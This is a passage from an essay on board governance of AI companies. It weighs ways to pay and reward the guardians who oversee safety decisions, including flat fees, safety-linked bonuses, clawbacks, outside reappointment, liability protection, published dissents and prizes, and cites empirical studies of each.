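When b rises from 1 to 2, the director stops working on safety. The director cares about safety as much as before, but commercial work now pays so well that safety work is no longer worth the effort. In the last row, the company adds a payment of 0.5 for each unit of safety effort, which restores that effort to its earlier level. The company can make this payment only if it can measure safety effort.

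The result depends on g. Careful testing can also make a product more reliable and easier to sell, in which case g is negative and commercial pay increases both kinds of effort. That is plausible for everyday defects, but much less so when a board has to decide whether to hold back a finished AI model while a competitor releases its own. In the formal model, the problem is also limited time, while for a part-time director the greater danger may be that money makes a risky plan look safer than it is.

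### Flat fees and no equity

The simplest response is to give guardians a fixed fee and forbid them to own stock, which brings b close to zero. Most American charities go further and pay their directors nothing. Francie Ostrower surveyed more than 5,100 of them for the Urban Institute's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007) and found that 2% paid board members. The share was 10% among those spending over $40 million a year.

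Supervising an AI company takes far more time than sitting on a typical charity's board, so an unpaid post would attract mainly the rich and the retired. A good salary does not have to drive away people who care about the mission. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, 2013) examines a Mexican recruitment drive for public-sector jobs that advertised 5,000 pesos a month in some randomly chosen places and 3,750 in others. The higher offer attracted more capable applicants, and they were no less motivated by public service.

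With a flat fee, however, a director who skims the papers earns as much as one who studies them. A generous fee also makes directors afraid to lose their seats, which gives influence to whoever decides on reappointment. A flat fee avoids the need to measure safety, but someone still has to set it. If the guardians set their own fee, they may overpay themselves, as critics said Hershey's trustees did before Pennsylvania capped their pay.

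### Pay tied to safety measures

A company could instead reward directors for safety work that it can observe. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (2008), in *Do Directors Perform for Pay?*, found that directors of large American companies attended more board meetings when they received a fee for each one, even though the average fee was only about $1,000. Attendance is easy to count, but it is harder to measure whether a director asked the right question.

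Many companies already tie executives' bonuses to social or environmental targets. Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach, Gaizka Ormazabal and colleagues (2023) examined listed companies in 21 countries for *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* and found that the share using such targets rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that adopted them tended to improve on measures such as carbon emissions, but their financial results did not improve. This is modest evidence that such targets work, because companies choose when to adopt them, and a company that already plans to cut emissions has good reason to promise its executives a bonus for doing so.

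The targets also seem easy to hit. In *ESG Overperformance?* (2024), Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found that 63% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, used such targets in 2023. About 2% of those companies reported missing all of them, while 22% missed all their financial targets. The more likely explanation is that boards set the social targets low or judged them generously, though executives may instead have tried harder to meet them. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that at almost all the S&P 100 companies with such pay, outsiders could not tell whether it gave executives a real incentive or just more money.

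Even an honest safety measure creates the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, because rewarding the safety work that is measured draws attention away from the safety work that isn't. A director who earns a bonus for the number of completed tests will want more tests, and may spend less time asking whether they are the right ones. A bonus for a low number of reported incidents would be worse, because it would reward directors for not hearing about incidents.

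This design also gives the most power to whoever writes the measure. If managers write the company's safety framework and the guardians' bonus depends on compliance with it, managers in effect decide what the guardians are paid for. An outside body could choose the measures, but it would then be defining the mission in practice. The safest measures are narrow duties of diligence, such as reading an assessor's findings before a vote, and the bonuses should be small.

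### Deferred pay and clawback

Some harm appears years after a decision, so a company could hold back part of a director's fee and keep it if serious misconduct comes to light. If it held back $100,000 each year, a director could lose $500,000 after five years. Britain introduced a stronger version for bankers after the financial crisis. Since 2015, banks have had to be able to reclaim bonuses from senior staff for at least seven years, a power known as clawback.

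The threat of a clawback can shift misconduct instead of stopping it. Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. Executives manipulated the accounting less, but they made up for it with spending changes that the clawbacks did not cover, such as cutting research to raise that year's profit.

For an AI company, the bigger difficulty is that a clawback would punish directors for approving a model that causes visible harm, but not for delaying one that would have helped doctors, because nobody can identify the patients who lost out. Directors with money at stake would therefore lean toward delay. Investors would object, and so might members of the public who needed the product.

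A small penalty can also weaken a sense of duty. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups there roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended. Parents apparently came to see lateness as something they could buy. Directors have more at stake than a small fine, but a company should be wary of penalties that directors could treat as a fee for neglecting their duties.

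A fairer rule would reclaim pay only from directors who hid a warning or approved a release without reading the evidence, whatever happened afterward. An arbitrator whom neither the board nor investors had chosen could judge these cases, applying terms that everyone had agreed to before the decision. The sitting board should not judge them, because its members would be reluctant to punish a friend and might be happy to punish a critic.

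### Fixed terms and reappointment by an outside body

Guardians who choose their own successors can reward one another with further terms. An outside body, such as a panel named by judges, universities or an attorney general, could make these appointments instead. It could drop a director with a poor record without anyone having to prove a breach of duty.

The guardians would then answer to that body in practice, if not in name. A panel that disliked caution could replace the cautious directors one by one, and politicians or the company would soon take an interest in who sat on it. Directors nearing the end of a term would also have a reason to please the panel.

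A single long term avoids that last problem. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot serve again, so they gain nothing by courting the governments that appointed them. The drawback is that nobody can easily remove a mediocre member before the term ends. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, serve one-year terms that their fellow trustees renew.

The panel would have less influence over the mission if it could refuse a second term only for failures listed in advance, such as missed meetings or an undisclosed conflict of interest. Guardians would still choose the candidates, and the panel would have to publish its reason for rejecting one.

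### Protection from liability

A company can also remove a penalty instead of adding a reward. OpenAI's founding certificate protects directors who follow the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. Companies often promise to cover directors' legal costs as well, and Rijo lists indemnification terms among Anthropic's exhibits. Such protection makes caution less risky for directors without paying them for it, so it does not require a measure of success.

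The protection covers careless directors as well as brave ones. A board that delayed or released a model without looking at the evidence could say it had acted for the mission. Directors could also stretch the word "safety" to cover decisions that have little to do with it. Whoever interprets that word therefore decides how far the protection reaches. The directors will interpret it at first, and a court will do so only if someone sues.

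Directors' protection could depend on a written record, made before the vote, of the danger they saw and the evidence they had read. A court would not need to decide whether they were right. Directors who had considered the danger and read the evidence would lose nothing by having to record it.

### Published reasons and dissents

That record would also be useful to outsiders if the board later published it, along with the views of any director who disagreed. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, provides good evidence of the effects of publication. Its interest-rate committee had taped its meetings for years, mostly without its members' knowledge. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Fed began publishing them, each with a five-year delay.

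In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared meetings before and after the change and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyze the language of the transcripts. They also found signs of conformity, but less experienced members seemed to prepare more thoroughly, and the researchers concluded that this benefit probably outweighed the loss.

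For AI guardians, short written reasons would probably be better than transcripts, because they would show whether the board had considered a warning while leaving directors free to think aloud. The board would still choose which facts to include, and it might settle the real argument in private before writing anything down. Letting each director publish a dissent would limit this, because one person could supply the facts that the majority left out. Dangerous technical details would have to be published later or kept secret, and an outside assessor could check that the board had not also withheld details because they were embarrassing.

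This design has no formal measure. Employees, officials and journalists each judge the same record by their own standards, so no single group gains control. The loudest may still gain influence, particularly if directors start writing mainly to avoid bad headlines.

### Reputation and prizes

Guardians already care what respected people think of them, and recognition can be a powerful reward for someone who believes in a cause. Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Kelsey Jack (2014) tested this in *No Margin, No Mission?*, an experiment with more than 1,200 hairdressers and barbers in Zambia whom a health organization recruited to sell condoms and teach customers about HIV. Some received a share of the sales price, some earned stars on a public chart in their shop, and some received nothing. Those who earned stars sold about twice as many condoms as the rest.

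Unlike the experimenters, who could count condoms, a prize committee can't count disasters that didn't happen. It would notice a director who publicly blocked a famous model long before one who quietly persuaded managers to fix it. A large prize might therefore encourage the drastic gestures that Fried and Reiter fear from guardians. It would also give its donors a say in what counts as serving humanity, and many people rich enough to fund such a prize own shares in AI companies or have strong opinions about how fast those companies should move.

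The Ibrahim Prize, for former African leaders who governed well and left office when their terms ended, reduces some of these risks. It pays $5 million over ten years, and its committee has often found nobody who deserved it. Because the winners have already left office, the committee can judge their whole record and has no leverage over anyone in power. A prize for AI guardians could work the same way, awarded after a delay of several years by judges with no stake in the industry. The judges would need access to the board's records, or they would end up rewarding the retired directors who described their own work most persuasively.
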